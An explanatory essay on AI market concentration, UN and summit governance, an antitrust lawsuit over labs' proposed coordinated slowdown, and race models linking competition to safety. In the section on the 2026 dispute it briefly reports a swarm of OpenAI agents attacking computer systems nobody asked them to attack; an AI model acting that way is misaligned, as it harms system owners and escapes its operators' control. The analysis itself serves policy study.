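The UN addressed dependence more directly than the summit did. The General Assembly gave its scientific panel a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document evidence and disagreements in a way that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. Members serve in a personal capacity, and the panel plans to update its July 2026 report through the year. The panel can measure concentration and describe possible responses, but it has no mandate to tell governments to act against a company.

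The panel warned that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data pipelines may gain access to AI while "losing practical control over its ...". It gives the example of a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. Models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little training data, and safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit how people in the region use the technology. A government that cannot inspect or adapt the model has to wait for its foreign supplier to fix it.

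The panel also mentioned the "coercive power" of withdrawing compute. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, had argued similarly in New Delhi that every hospital and government needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Mistral sells an alternative to American AI, so he had a commercial reason to say this. But Nolan found the worry widespread in Europe after President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland.

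The possible responses the panel listed included local data centres, training programmes, open-weight models, and cheaper API access and computing credits for local developers. The panel thought frontier development had become so expensive that countries might need to pool their money, data, energy and staff. It added that a Global Fund on AI might help pay for this.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for that fund at the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026), a transcript of his speech, puts the target at $3 billion for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. He described this as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of the very largest. The fund would come to about $25 million each if shared equally among the 118 countries that take no part in the main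 discussions of AI governance. Microsoft said at the summit that it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the global South by 2030. Guterres's fund could pay for teachers, datasets and modest computing centres, but it would hardly change the supply of compute.

Governments discussed many of these problems at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They stressed that developing countries in particular need the capacity to develop and govern AI, as well as access to it. This goes beyond the New Delhi Declaration's emphasis on affordability and is close to what Garg's working group had heard.

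The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four points on which the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One concerns AI's promise for development, and another concerns human rights and the protection of children. A third is that persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills "continue to shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI". The last is that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The point on divides comes closest to market concentration, but it compares countries and does not cover the market shares of the firms that supply them.

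### A domestic data centre with foreign suppliers

Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, thinks the UN has confused spreading AI around the world with challenging market concentration. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), he calls these "fundamentally different governance objectives". He argues that rapid adoption brings more users and investment into a market that a few companies already dominate. He gives the example of a country whose own firms build data centres but still rely on Nvidia chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services, and OpenAI models.

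As a hypothetical example, suppose the world buys a million AI chips a year, 800,000 of them from one designer. A country with no AI computing of its own then orders 10,000 more from the same designer for a new data centre. Its researchers and companies gain a great deal, and the designer's share of the world market rises from 80% to 80.2% (810,000 of 1,010,000 chips).

The effects differ at other layers. The local company that runs the building is a new competitor in data centre hosting, so concentration may fall there. If the company licenses cloud software from Microsoft, Microsoft gets part of its revenue. If its customers use the centre to reach OpenAI's models, OpenAI gains users. The country then has more AI within its borders, while three foreign suppliers have more business.

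Pooling and open-weight models offer a partial answer. If the country downloads an open-weight model and runs it in its own data centre, it can keep sensitive data within its borders and switch to a better model without asking anyone, and the developer cannot revoke access. Owning the chips also gives some protection against a supplier that stops selling, because installed chips are harder to take away than rented ones. But as the panel points out, the developer cannot monitor misuse of a model run this way, and users can remove its safeguards.

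This reduces the country's dependence more than it reduces concentration in chips. Pooling orders could reduce both, depending on what the countries buy. Ten countries that each need 10,000 chips could place one order for 100,000. Buying from the dominant designer might get them a discount but would raise its share to 81.8%, while buying from its rivals would lower that share to 72.7%. The rivals' chips might cost more or be slower, and one country alone would rarely order enough to make it worthwhile for a rival to adapt its products.

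India is trying a version of pooling at home. Its AI programme aims to provide more than 38,000 GPUs, the processors that run most AI, as public infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). Garg proposed extending shared access to other countries through MAITRI. The arrangement could give universities and start-ups an alternative to commercial clouds, but its effect on chip designers would depend on whose processors it used.

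McNeil has the same worry about the Global Fund, which may rely on donated computing time, models and expertise from dominant firms. A government can spend a cash grant with any supplier, but Microsoft cloud credits only with Microsoft. The panel's suggestion of computing credits for local developers has the same drawback. McNeil is right that wider access does not by itself reduce concentration, but the two aims need not conflict if donors give cash and buyers consider competition when choosing suppliers. He accepts that the UN cannot pass binding resolutions to redistribute control over AI, but he objects that it criticises concentration while promoting a form of development that strengthens the same companies.

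### The meetings in 2027

The United Nations (2026) has scheduled its second Global Dialogue for New York in May 2027. The co-chairs' summary of the first dialogue points to the second, so the divides in computing power and skills will probably be discussed again. A delegation could raise suppliers' market power there, since the price and terms of computing are part of the divide.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti wants to stress participation by everyone, including developing countries, and closer links between rules, science and practical uses. Market concentration was not among the priorities that La Télé reported. In August the government set the summit's strategic direction, put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge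 of implementing it, and planned to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising the summit (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes calls for Geneva to give less weight to private corporations than New Delhi did. That would address corporate influence over the agenda but would not necessarily add competition to the topics discussed.

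In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India and China. It has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI. If British officials wanted the compact to address market concentration, they could start from the 2024 joint statement, which Britain's competition authority signed.

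## Would less concentration make AI safer? The 2026 dispute over cooperation between labs

Competition authorities usually want rivals to compete harder, but some AI developers now want to slow down together. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, which he runs.

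Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step might break American competition law, so Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, but said the work did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation.

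On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, making subscriptions worth less. They want three times their losses and a court order to stop. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It relies on press reports and the executives' own words, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

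Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object to companies replacing "individual accountability" with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, so some of their evidence is weak. If Anthropic invites evaluators in and OpenAI copies it, neither has promised to release less. A statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, may matter more. He confirmed that the company had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. If the companies discussed how to test models, the plaintiffs gain little evidence, but a discussion of release dates would help them a great deal.

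### Why an agreement to slow down is legally risky

Suppose four companies each charge $20 a month for a chatbot and release a better model every six months, because any that waited longer would lose customers. If all four agree to wait a year, subscribers pay the same price for older models and can't switch to a competitor with a newer one. Economists call this an output restriction, and it harms customers in much the same way as an agreement to raise prices.

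Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains how American courts would approach such an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output restrictions "per se", without hearing the justification, because such agreements rarely help competition.

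Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a defence. An American engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. But a company that relied on this argument would risk years of litigation.

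The legal risk depends on how the labs cooperate. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others then stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, the scheme is easier to defend than a direct pact, though one company's failed test still holds back another's product. A direct pact with notification, verification and penalties is the most likely to work, but those terms would also prove in court that an agreement existed.

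In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a "business review letter", in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another thought competition agencies should not trade off competition against safety at all, and a third preferred that governments regulate frontier developers directly. The Chamber represents businesses and published the answers without names, so they are more a sample of expert arguments than a poll.

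Guidance would help with only part of the problem, because a letter from the Department of Justice describes what that department will do but does not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. Such a letter would not have prevented the September lawsuit. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) therefore supports a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill. However, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that existing law already leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

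Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at defined thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. The statute would also leave the decision to legislators. An American waiver would leave companies exposed elsewhere, and no authority in Europe could grant one, as Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

### A proposed ceiling on capability

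On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the metric, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

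Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. Companies also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces behaviour that scores well. This can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

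An agreed ceiling is legally riskier than joint testing because it limits how good a product any member may sell. Its effect on market concentration would depend on whom it binds. It would narrow the gap if it stopped the leaders while others gained on them, but would preserve the ranking if companies agreed to slow in proportion. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That assurance is a reasonable way to recruit reluctant companies, but it would also concern a competition lawyer.

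In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want the industry to police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. Anthropic's position gives it a motive for one, but does not show that the danger is invented, and even the subscribers' lawsuit does not allege that it is.

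### Fewer racers

The classic argument that fewer developers are safer comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They modelled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

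A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can maintain a safety level of Δ/e (up to a maximum of 1), where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level to 0.3. It would then have a 30% chance of a prize worth 1, which is no better than staying behind and having a 60% chance that the leader succeeds, an outcome worth 0.5 to the second team. If the leader chose a higher safety level,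 the second team would do better by overtaking it.

If a third team enters with a capability of 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. A weak entrant with a capability of 0.4 would change nothing, but more entrants make a close second more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster at this level of enmity is 42% with two teams and 67% with five.

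These percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Lowering enmity to 0.25 reduces the chance of disaster in the three-team race above from 80% to 60%. If each team knows only its own capability, and skill counts for much more than cutting corners, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the best of many teams is more likely to be good enough to win carefully. The model contains no government and no means for the teams to make a binding agreement.

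The model's most doubtful assumption is that safety only ever slows a team down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers and rivals copy them. In the model's terms, some precautions would then raise a team's score. Amodei's evidence is his experience of recruiting. Candidates told other companies that they had chosen Anthropic for a particular practice, and those companies took an interest in it. This is plausible for practices that outsiders can see, but less so for how a company handles a dangerous flaw that only it knows about. Amodei accepts that there is also a race to the bottom. Employees of several leading labs acknowledged in July 2026 that they faced "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

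A second argument for having few developers is that they can reach agreement more easily. Four companies have six pairs that must trust each other, and twelve have 66. A common auditor reduces the problem because it needs only one team of inspectors per company, but good inspectors are also scarce. When the Future of Life Institute asked all labs in 2023 to pause large training runs for six months, none did. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. The four companies in the lawsuit could perhaps overcome that doubt among themselves, but a workable pause would also need labs in other countries, including Chinese developers of open-weight models.

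Neither argument counts against all competition policy. The European order that reopened WhatsApp to rival assistants gives existing developers another way to reach customers, and it need not create a new frontier lab. Cheaper chips, by contrast, could let more companies train frontier models. Someone who accepts the race model could without contradiction support the WhatsApp order and worry about cheaper chips.

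### Single points of failure

The opposite argument is that a society that relies on a few models can suffer many failures at once. If ten banks use the same model to detect fraud, and it has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year, all ten have a 1% chance of losing their fraud detection together. If five unrelated models served two banks each, the chance that at least one model failed would rise to about 5% a year, but all ten banks would lose their fraud detection in the same year only about once in ten billion years.

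Many AI models run on the same chips and clouds, and developers train them on similar data, so they are not fully independent. Five chatbots that all depend on one cloud company provide much less protection than their number suggests. To avoid single points of failure, governments would have to consider chips, clouds, data and models separately.

The same numbers support the opposite conclusion if the failure harms everyone. Suppose that each developer has a 1% chance of losing control of a system that could cripple the internet. The risk is 1% with one developer and nearly 5% with five, and racing could raise it further by making them less careful. The diversity that protects a bank from a faulty supplier does not protect the public from the most careless developer. Much of the disagreement about concentration and safety is therefore about which kind of failure is more likely or more serious.

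Governments at Bletchley commissioned an expert review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, published in January 2025, weeks before the Paris summit, had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that if finance, cybersecurity and defence depend on a few models, one flaw could disrupt them all at once. The Paris summit's declaration also mentioned concentration.

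The second edition, published in February 2026 shortly before the New Delhi summit, has no such section, though the experts did not retract the earlier warning. Its chapter on systemic risks covers effects on jobs and human autonomy. The parallel with the two declarations proves little, because the second edition focused more narrowly on risks emerging at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Concentration can also make developers harder to hold to account. If a regulator suspends one of two equal suppliers, half of users need a replacement, perhaps including the regulator's own government, compared with a tenth if there were ten suppliers. A regulator can inspect two companies more easily than ten, but may find it harder to punish either. A government that depends on a company for its hospitals or army also has less freedom to write rules the company dislikes, and the company has more money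 to spend on influencing who writes them.

### Do safety rules protect the largest firms?

Vice President JD Vance made a version of the regulatory capture argument in Paris, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson applied this argument to the waiver request, although he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that companies that want both regulation and an exemption are "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request for a "broad" exemption, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one.

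Civil society groups, including those behind the open letter before Bletchley, share the suspicion, but while Vance wants fewer rules, they want binding rules that the companies haven't written. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with the AI industry on 29 September, and that Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Critics of regulatory capture have little reason to prefer a voluntary accord to a statute, because an accord needs the companies' consent, which gives them at least as much influence over its terms.

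There is some evidence that regulation can increase concentration. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the European data protection rules that Vance criticised. They tracked which outside suppliers provided technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, to more than 27,000 websites. A week after the rules took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in advertising, which regulators examined most closely.

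Unlike those rules, frontier AI laws exempt small developers from most duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and applies its heaviest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover a start-up that builds an application on someone else's model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry systemic risk. This lower threshold can reach smaller developers, especially as computing gets cheaper.

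The costs also look small beside that revenue. In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The set-up cost could cover several months' work at a company with ten employees, but it is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at California's threshold. The estimate is for a different set of rules, so it only roughly indicates what a frontier developer would pay.

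AI companies and their backers have lobbied both for and against regulation, which complicates the claim that incumbents demand it. Amodei describes Anthropic's support for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But Leading the Future, a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored RAISE. Meta funded its own group in California to support candidates who favour light regulation. If frontier rules reliably protected the largest firms, more of those firms would presumably support them.

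Anthropic may still be acting out of self-interest. It already published safety policies and tested its models, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost a rival that did neither. But it has that advantage because it did the work early, and others can catch up by doing the same. A stronger reason for concern is that Amodei now wants more than transparency. He proposes technical testing of frontier models, similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies American aircraft, and his November principles for legislation include audits and speed limits.

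The investor David Sacks mocked Amodei's wishes as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Aviation does, but Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The cost of designing an airliner would probably keep that market concentrated even without certification, and training costs may do the same in AI. The example shows that strict safety rules can coexist with a successful industry, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who also wants many competitors. A legislature could reduce the conflict between safety rules and competition by paying for the tests itself or charging for them in proportion to revenue, so that a challenger whose model has crossed the computing threshold would not pay the same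 fee as the market leader.
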